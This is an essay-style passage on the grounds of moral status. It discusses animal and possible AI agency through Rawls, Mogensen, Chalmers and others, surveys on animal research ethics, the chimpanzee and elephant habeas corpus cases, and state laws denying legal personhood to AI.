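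Simoneau-Gilbert tentatively suggests that people may be justified in holding some domesticated animals responsible for what they do, and that recognising animals as agents reveals further ways of harming them. Neither suggestion implies a higher moral status. Being a moral agent might even leave a dog worse off, if its owner began to blame it for biting when he would once have blamed himself. She also cites Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders's argument that some AI systems could be moral agents but not moral patients, and gives self-driving cars as a possible example. If a car that feels nothing can be an agent, then this kind of agency gives it no claim to moral status.

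### Rawls's two moral powers

John Rawls gave moral capacities a larger role. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he held that people are owed equal justice because they have two moral powers (Baldwin, 2023, *Rawls and Animal Moral Personality*). The first is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, which is a view of what makes life worthwhile. The second is the capacity for a sense of justice, which includes a desire to act on fair principles. Everyone who has both powers to at least a minimum degree has the same claim to justice, just as every point inside a circle is equally inside it.

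Rawls thought that cruelty to animals was wrong and that their ability to feel pleasure and pain gives people duties of compassion towards them. But he did not think people owe animals justice in the strict sense. His principles of justice do protect religious freedom as a basic liberty, so a religion that sacrifices animals might have a claim that overrides laws protecting them.

Baldwin argues that some animals may have both powers, an idea of what is worthwhile and a sense of justice, though to a lesser degree than most humans. He describes a dog that always sits in the same chair when his owner is out. The dog may be pursuing his own idea of what is worthwhile, and he revises it if he discovers that a sofa in another room gets the afternoon sun. One objection is that Rawls had long-term aims in mind. Baldwin replies that animals plan too, as when a bird builds a nest for her young. His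 evidence for a sense of justice comes from research on social play and on animals' dislike of unequal treatment.

A dog's attachment to a chair is a weak example of a conception of the good. If it counts, almost any animal with stable likes and dislikes has such a conception, and Rawls's first power requires little more than sentience. Care for others, such as an orca's attachment to her calf, would be a better example, because Rawls's description of the power includes wanting particular others to flourish. The evidence about unequal treatment is also ambiguous, because an animal that protests when its neighbour gets better food may just want the better food. A protest at getting *more* than its neighbour would be much better evidence of a sense of justice.

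Even if some animals have both powers, Rawls's theory would treat them strangely. A dog that just met the minimum would have a full claim to justice, while one that just missed it would have none. Baldwin suggests that this all-or-nothing rule may need rethinking. But Rawls said only that the two powers are enough for a claim to justice, and deliberately left open whether they are necessary. So someone can accept his account of what people owe one another and still argue that we owe animals justice because they can suffer.

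### Thinking and choosing without feeling

The animals in these arguments are all sentient, so it is hard to tell whether their agency gives them any moral claim apart from their sentience. Wilcox (2020), in *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status*, holds that a being has moral status if and only if it can act intentionally, but also that all such agents are sentient and all sentient beings are agents. He argues that to enjoy the taste of an apple, an animal must want that taste, and that wanting it gives the animal a motive to act. This is a plausible reason to think that all sentient animals are agents, but it doesn't show that all agents are sentient.

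Mogensen imagines an agent called Artemis, perhaps an alien or a robot, who never feels joy, sorrow, pleasure or pain. She reflects on what to do, makes sensible judgements about what is worthwhile and acts on them. She is well informed, and nobody has manipulated her into having her values. Mogensen thinks that nothing can be good or bad for Artemis, because what is good for someone has to resonate with them and nothing resonates with her. Philosophers who think that some things, such as knowledge, are good for people whatever they feel could reply that things can be good or bad for Artemis too.

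Mogensen then argues that someone could still wrong Artemis, because people owe each other some things that have nothing to do with welfare. For example, it would be wrong to slip meat into a vegan housemate's stew, even if the protein did her good and she never noticed. This would be wrong even if she avoided meat purely for the animals' sake, so the wrong isn't just ignoring her view of what is good for *her*. Artemis has convictions too, and Mogensen sees no reason why people should be free to override them just because she has no welfare. If he is right, philosophers who say that only a being with interests can have moral status have defined it too narrowly.

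In his other argument, he asks whether it would be permissible to kill any number of beings like Artemis to give a hamster a juicy berry, and expects most readers to say no. Killing a person against her will also seems about equally wrong whether she is happy or depressed, which suggests that the wrong doesn't depend mainly on how much welfare she loses.

Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, reaches a similar conclusion about beings he calls Vulcans, who are conscious but, unlike the Vulcans in *Star Trek*, have no good or bad feelings. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive, and that a Vulcan matters about as much as a human. To support this, he imagines people whose feelings are extremely faint. Hardly anyone would say they matter only a fraction as much as the rest of us. Chalmers then asks why the small step from faint feelings to none should make a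 huge moral difference.

Sentientists, who hold that only beings with good or bad feelings have moral status, can answer that the last step, from faint feelings to none, is different in kind, because someone with faint feelings still cares a little about what happens, while a Vulcan doesn't care at all. Shepherd, in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, quotes David DeGrazia's example of angels who do what is right but feel nothing when they succeed or fail. DeGrazia thinks the angels have no moral status because they have nothing at stake.

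In *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, Smithies suggests that killing a Vulcan may seem so terrible because other beings value the Vulcan. A rainforest can matter in this way too. Destroying one for one's own convenience would be monstrous, even though nobody can wrong a rainforest. Chalmers and Mogensen both reply that killing a Vulcan still seems wrong if we imagine that no one else values it or would be affected. This is a good reply, but it relies on our being able to imagine a being without feelings, which someone who pictures a calm, reserved man has not done.

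Smithies also doubts that Vulcans want anything. He uses Warren Quinn's example of a man with a strange urge to turn on every radio he sees. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, and turning on the radios gives him no pleasure. Smithies thinks this urge gives the man no reason to act and isn't really a desire, and he thinks the same of Vulcans' motives. Chalmers answers that the radio man doesn't think he is achieving anything, whereas a Vulcan may work on a scientific problem because she judges it important. So they disagree about whether judging something important is enough for it to matter to you, or whether you also have to feel something about it. Sytsma and Machery's participants protected intelligent aliens without giving weight to what they could feel, but a popular intuition doesn't settle the question.

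It is also unclear whether Artemis would need to be conscious to have moral status. Chalmers thinks consciousness is probably necessary. Mogensen suggests that a being may need conscious experience to be autonomous, because experience seems to be what justifies our beliefs about our surroundings. Some people with brain damage can correctly guess that an object is in front of them without consciously seeing it, but they don't seem justified in believing that it is there. Shepherd, however, finds it hard to see why a Vulcan's experiences should make the moral difference if they feel neither good nor bad. People who grant moral status to Vulcans may then have to consider granting it to unconscious agents too.

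This debate has few consequences for animals, because Chalmers thinks the ability to feel good or bad evolved so early that almost any conscious animal probably has it. It matters more for AI. He thinks current systems are closer to thinking and perceiving than to feeling, so conscious AI may arrive before AI that can suffer. If sentientists are right, people could treat such systems as tools, and might deliberately build them without feelings to avoid causing suffering, but this policy could be a moral catastrophe if Chalmers is right.

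Mogensen still doesn't think people would owe an unfeeling AI everything they owe one another. Needing money for food gives a person a claim to help, but wanting money to give to a church does not, even if the person cares more about the church than about eating. Duties to help depend on welfare, and Artemis has no welfare. People could therefore refuse if she asked for more computing power to finish a proof, but they would still need a good reason to destroy her or rewrite her values.

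Tahlequah won sympathy by carrying her dead calf, which observers took as a sign that she was like them or that she could be hurt. Artemis would probably not win much sympathy, since she could never grieve for anyone. Monsó and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on this reaction. If Tahlequah does care for her calves, people have a reason not to separate her from them, and that reason would be just as strong if nobody had ever seen her mourn.

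## How these arguments are used in research ethics, courts and legislation

Judges, officials and scientists often have to decide what happens to a particular animal, and many of them put their reasons in writing, as do the people trying to persuade them. In psychology experiments, researchers choose which capacities participants hear about, but the people in these disputes choose which ones to bring up. Their documents show which capacities they expected to be persuasive, and court judgments also show which reasons the judges called decisive. As in a survey, the stated reasons may not be the real ones.

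### Reasons for sparing great apes

Chimpanzees and the other great apes are the only group of animals on which many countries have banned invasive research. Aguilera, Perez Gomez and DeGrazia (2021), in *Should biomedical research with great apes be restricted?*, collected the published reasons for and against such bans. Their search found 60 articles on research that could harm the apes and was not mainly meant to benefit them. Two of the researchers read every article and recorded only the reasons its author endorsed. Twenty-five articles favoured a total ban, 21 favoured partial restrictions and 14 opposed restrictions.

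The articles gave 110 different reasons, mentioned 315 times in all. Reasons about the apes' moral standing were the most common, with 103 mentions in favour of restrictions and 1 against. Most of these were about the apes' similarity to humans (59 in favour, 1 against). The one mention against came from a 1982 article suggesting that apes may seem so similar to us only because of training or mimicry, an objection people now also make about chatbots.

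Authors who argued from similarity most often cited mental and behavioural capacities (15 mentions), followed by shared ancestry (10), similar conscious experiences (9) and moral behaviour (8). In another 32 mentions, authors cited what apes can think or feel without comparing them to humans. Authors who argue this way don't have to explain why resembling humans matters. Aguilera and colleagues found that authors seldom explained why any of these capacities should raise an animal's moral standing.

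When authors named specific capacities, they mentioned social interaction 14 times, complex emotions 13, rational thought 12, and intense suffering and self-awareness 11 each. Tool use, which once seemed to define humanity, had 7 mentions, and planning had only 3. So the authors didn't rely mainly on intelligence. Caring for others wasn't a separate category, though emotions, social interaction or moral behaviour may include some of it.

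### Why the most common reason may not be the most influential

A reason can appear in many articles without changing anyone's mind. Fourteen of the 60 articles came from one journal, *Alternatives to Laboratory Animals*, and a few authors wrote three or more articles each, so a reason they repeated was counted each time. Aguilera and colleagues found a potential conflict of interest in 84 per cent of the articles that favoured a total ban and half of those that opposed restrictions, usually because an author or journal had ties to an organisation that had taken a side. Nearly half of the articles were opinion pieces or conference proceedings.

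Defenders of the research hardly took part in an argument about moral standing, so the count of 103 to 1 also doesn't show that they lost one. Only two of the 60 articles cited another article in the review to criticise its view. Someone who thinks a vaccine justifies harming chimpanzees may agree that chimpanzees matter a great deal, and argue about the vaccine instead. On the scientific and medical questions the two sides were almost even, with 44 mentions for restrictions and 45 against.

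The American decision to stop the research shows how a less common reason can matter more. In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, recommended much stricter conditions for using chimpanzees, and in 2015 the National Institutes of Health ended invasive research on them. The committee's chair, Jeffrey Kahn, and three colleagues explained the recommendations in one of the 60 articles. Aguilera and colleagues recorded four reasons from it, all about whether the research was valuable or necessary and none about moral standing. But the committee wrote in its report that chimpanzees' closeness to humans calls for a stronger justification for using them. Moral status may therefore have affected how necessary an experiment had to be, while the evidence about alternatives determined which experiments failed that test.

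### What the public accepts as a justification

*The ethics of animal research* (Joffe, Bara and colleagues, 2016) surveyed about 1,300 members of the public in Canada and the United States and 194 Canadian medical students about common arguments for harmful research on mammals. The public respondents came from two online panels, a city festival and a children's hospital. Respondents said whether each argument was a good enough reason to use animals in medical research, and then whether certain replies made it much less convincing. The table shows how many accepted the five arguments that appeal to something special about humans or their interests.

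| Argument | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Humans have more advanced mental abilities | 24% | 28% |
| Humans are a special kind, to which we have more obligations | 29% | 43% |
| We have duties only to those who can agree to the same duties | 18% | 15% |
| Evolution dictates that we make sure our species survives | 34% | 35% |
| We must sacrifice animals to save humans, as in a lifeboat | 36% | 45% |

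By comparison, 55 per cent of the public accepted the argument that animal experiments benefit humans greatly. Joffe and colleagues point out that this argument is incomplete, because experiments on unwilling humans might also bring great benefits. Anyone who relies on it has to explain why only animals may be used. Since most respondents rejected the usual explanations, the researchers suggest that support for animal research may lack a sound philosophical rationale.

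That conclusion is a little too strong. Respondents judged whether each argument was good enough by itself, but a person may think that large benefits and a difference in mental abilities justify an experiment only when combined. The survey also included replies to the arguments for animal research but no arguments against it for respondents to criticise. No animal researchers helped to write the questions, and only 19 of the 319 invited scientists and academic paediatricians took part.

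The survey also included the overlap argument, as a reply to the claim about mental abilities. Respondents read that babies and people with severe brain damage lack these abilities, and that some animals may have more of them. Sixty per cent of the public said this made the claim much less convincing. Among those who had accepted the claim, 48 per cent of the 293 members of the public and 37 per cent of the 46 medical students said so. Public support for harmful research still changed little, from 44 per cent at the start to 41 per cent at the end, and the medical students' support stayed at 80 per cent. Public opposition rose from 42 to 59 per cent, partly because the final question no longer offered "never thought about it" as an answer.

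Respondents were also asked what makes it wrong to experiment on vulnerable humans, such as babies or people with advanced Alzheimer's disease. The most common answer was "they are still human", chosen by 49 per cent of the public and 60 per cent of the medical students. Only 23 per cent of the public chose their ability to feel things such as joy and pain. Many people therefore seem to think, as Setiya does, that being human is enough to protect someone, but far fewer think that belonging to a special kind entitles humans to harm other animals. People can consistently hold the first view and reject the second, because a reason to protect every human need not justify experimenting on a dog.

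The survey can't show whether people attach more importance to care or to intelligence, because the argument about mental abilities grouped a sense of right and wrong, empathy, planning, reading and talking together as examples. A respondent who thought empathy mattered morally but reading didn't had to accept or reject the whole list. *The ethics of animal research* (Joffe, Bara and colleagues, 2014), an earlier survey of hospital staff, used the same wording and found that 9 per cent of paediatricians and 15 per cent of nurses and respiratory therapists accepted the argument. Although 62 per cent of the paediatricians supported harmful research at the start, few thought that humans' superior abilities were enough to justify it.

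### A chimpanzee who could not owe anything

In law, a person is anything that can hold legal rights or duties, so legal personhood is different from moral status. A company is a legal person that can own a building and be sued, though hardly anyone thinks it can be wronged for its own sake. An animal can matter morally even if it can't bring a lawsuit. York University (2015) published a commentary on the first major chimpanzee case that draws this distinction and treats what morality might require of us as a separate question.

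In *What If Animals Are Moral Agents?*, Bryant describes a horse named Justice whose owner, Gwendolyn Vercher, starved and neglected him. A court convicted her of cruelty, but the compensation she had to pay covered his care only up to the hearing, and he needed special care for life. The Animal Legal Defense Fund sued her in the horse's name. The suit failed because the courts did not regard a horse as a legal person, although nobody in the case doubted that Vercher had wronged Justice or that the cruelty law was there to protect him.

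York University's commentary discusses the case of Tommy, a captive chimpanzee in upstate New York. In 2013 an advocacy group called the Nonhuman Rights Project sought a writ of habeas corpus for him, which is an order that makes a jailer justify holding someone. The group's lawyer Steven Wise recounts in *A New York Appellate Court Takes a First Swing at Chimpanzee Personhood* that the petition described chimpanzees as autonomous beings and supported this with expert statements.

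In *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery* (Peters, 2014), five appeal court judges ruled that chimpanzees can't have the legal rights of humans because they can't bear legal duties or be held accountable for what they do. The advocates had argued that Tommy could run his own life, but the court did not decide the case on autonomy. It required something close to what moral philosophers call moral agency, although Tommy's lawyers had asked only that he be protected.

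Babies can't bear legal duties either, though courts protect their liberty. The judges reasoned that a baby qualifies because humans in general can bear duties. This is the argument from species norms in legal form, and it faces the same problem from Kagan's golden retriever, which gains a person's mind from a vitamin. A chimpanzee that somehow learned to keep contracts would still fail the test because its species doesn't keep them. Because the judges now relied on the capacity to bear duties, the Nonhuman Rights Project changed its argument. In an appeal for another chimpanzee, Kiko, it objected to judging individuals by their species and also argued that Kiko himself could bear duties and responsibilities.

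According to animallaw.info, a judge ruled against Hercules and Leo, two chimpanzees at a state university on Long Island, because she considered herself bound by the ruling on Tommy. When another appeal court rejected the group's chimpanzee cases in 2017, it referred to a law professor's argument that animals lack the responsibility needed for legal standing. According to the summary in New York Appellate Digest (2017), this is why nobody has prosecuted chimpanzees, even those that killed or seriously injured people.

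Bryant thinks advocates give up too much when they concede that animals lack moral agency and argue only that babies lack it too. She suggests that if animals can make moral decisions and act on them, this similarity to humans might be a reason to recognise them as legal persons. She also notes that bearing an obligation could just mean being placed under one, as people already place billions of animals under an obligation to serve them. Medieval courts, she adds, tried animals for alleged crimes and gave them lawyers. But evidence of compassion might not satisfy judges like those in Tommy's case. They could agree that a chimpanzee comforts a friend out of sympathy and still say that nobody can make it pay a fine or keep a contract.

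### Happy the elephant

The best record of how judges treat claims about an animal's mind comes from the case of Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years. The Nonhuman Rights Project wanted the zoo to send her to a sanctuary. New York's highest court refused by five votes to two in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (DiFiore, 2022). Judges Wilson and Rivera wrote long dissents.

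The advocates cited almost every capacity that people have called distinctively human. Their experts described elephants' self-awareness, long-term memory, planning, problem-solving, teaching, communication, empathy and grief. Happy was the first elephant to recognise herself in a mirror. Joyce Poole, who had studied elephants in the field for over forty years, said people had wrongly thought many of these capacities were unique to humans.

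Poole's statement also described elephants' acts of care, such as helping injured companions to stand, feeding those that can't use their trunks, and guarding the bodies of the dead. She presented empathy, awareness of death, memory and learning as fundamental to autonomy. In her account, an elephant standing over a dead calf shows that elephants understand that death is permanent. Because the legal claim was for liberty, the advocates used care mainly as evidence that elephants direct their own lives, whereas an observer moved by Tahlequah might have stressed the mother's suffering.

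The majority accepted nearly all of this but held that it made no difference. DiFiore wrote that an animal's autonomy, intelligence and emotion don't determine whether it can use the writ, which protects humans' liberty "because they are humans". She also repeated the argument that animals can bear duties "neither individually nor collectively", but her first reason doesn't depend on it, because a human who could never bear a duty would still be human.

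Rivera called this circular, since the question was whether anyone other than a human could use the writ. It would be circular as a moral argument, but DiFiore was describing the purpose of a legal remedy, and she left the moral question to public debate and the legislature. Her judgment also describes animals as sentient beings and lists laws that protect them, such as those against cruelty and one that lets divorce courts consider a pet's best interests. A reader could accept her account of the writ and still think that the zoo was wronging Happy.

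DiFiore also objected on practical grounds to using capacities as a test. If autonomy gave an elephant a right to liberty, she asked, what about dolphins, dogs, cows, pigs and chickens, many of which people confine far more closely? She feared disruption to farming, medical research and pet ownership. A philosopher would take the fact that many species share a capacity as a reason to treat them alike, but the majority took it as a reason not to let the capacity count in law at all, because the consequences would be too large. This resembles the way people in the experiments discounted a pig's intelligence, although a judge may also have good reasons to leave such large changes to a legislature.

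### Two ways to lose the same case

The dissenting judges both wanted to help Happy, but they relied on her capacities in different ways. Judge Wilson opened with the story of Ota Benga, a Mbuti man whom the same zoo had exhibited in its monkey house in 1906, and then quoted Bentham's question about suffering. He argued that a being can hold rights without being able to bear duties, since the law already gives rights to children and forbids people to capture eagles, even though eagles have no duties. He then asked what we know about this animal and about how the zoo keeps her. Happy's intelligence mattered to him largely because it could make her suffering worse. He wrote that she knew that her companion Grumpy had died and that she was alone.

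So Wilson treated memory and self-awareness mostly as evidence of how captivity could hurt her. He would have sent the case back for a hearing, where the zoo could reply that moving her might harm her more. He said that nobody could make a similar case for an ant on present knowledge, and that nobody could make one for a dog because people have bred dogs to live with them.

Judge Rivera gave autonomy a more independent role. She thought that an autonomous animal has a right not to be held captive for human entertainment, and that captivity harms such an animal however good its care is. In her view, good veterinary treatment did not defeat the claim, whereas on Wilson's approach it would count in the zoo's favour. Her signs of autonomy included awareness of death and the capacity to grieve. She would have ordered the move to a sanctuary without a further hearing.

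Wilson was concerned mainly with what Happy felt, while Rivera was also concerned with what Happy was prevented from doing. Their disagreement resembles the one about the sow who cannot reach a piglet. DiFiore found a weakness in both dissents. Chickens also suffer in cages, and pigs can direct their own behaviour, so the fact that these animals are domesticated doesn't obviously explain why their suffering or autonomy should count for less. Neither dissenter claimed that Happy was the equal of a human. Wilson wrote that humans should have greater rights "if only because we make the rules", and Rivera wrote that human cognitive abilities far surpass those of other animals.

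In January 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court unanimously rejected a similar petition for five elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo. The Nonhuman Rights Project had again offered evidence that the animals were autonomous and had complex minds. The judges held that Colorado's habeas corpus law applies only to persons and that an elephant isn't one, however sophisticated its mental and social life. American advocates had by then argued from autonomy for more than ten years. Over that time, courts had gone from saying that animals lacked a necessary capacity to saying that no capacity would be enough.

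Judges elsewhere have been more receptive. Wilson cites an Argentine court that in 2016 granted a habeas petition for a chimpanzee called Cecilia and sent her to a sanctuary in Brazil. In 2020 the High Court in Islamabad ordered a zoo to give up an elephant. Its chief justice wrote that animals have emotions, feel pain and joy, and have a natural right to live in surroundings that meet their needs, an argument that doesn't depend on comparing them with humans in their ability to reason.

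### Laws that settle the question for AI in advance

Utah's House Bill 249, passed in 2024, forbids state and local government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for artificial intelligence, land, bodies of water, the weather, plants or nonhuman animals, among other things. No elephant or AI system had won legal personhood in Utah when the bill passed. Idaho had passed a shorter law in 2022 that also denies personhood to AI, animals and parts of the environment.

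Utah's law excludes lakes, which feel nothing, and elephants, which plan, remember and suffer. It also excludes AI systems, and people disagree about what those might come to do. All these have in common is that none of them is human, which suggests that this is why the law excludes them. The law therefore sets the same limit as the majority in Happy's case, and doesn't depend on any view about the minds of those it excludes. It also doesn't imply that they lack moral status, since cruelty to animals is still a crime in Utah.

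House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them legal personhood, and bar them from marrying, owning property or managing a company. It would also hold people and companies, rather than the AI system, responsible for harm the system causes. Liability is a practical reason to refuse personhood that doesn't depend on whether AI systems can feel. If a program could be a legal person, the company behind it might try to shift the blame to the program and leave it without money to pay for the damage.

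That reason would hold even if the program could suffer or could keep every contract it made, although a program that kept its contracts might pass the test of bearing duties better than Tommy did. The declaration that AI is nonsentient, by contrast, is a factual claim, true or false regardless of what a legislature decides. Most people thought the AI systems of 2024 were nonsentient, but the typical respondent in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, expert or not, gave a substantial chance that AI with experiences would exist by 2034. If such a system appeared, Ohio's courts might still have to treat it as nonsentient, and its owner could cite the law in response to objections about its treatment.
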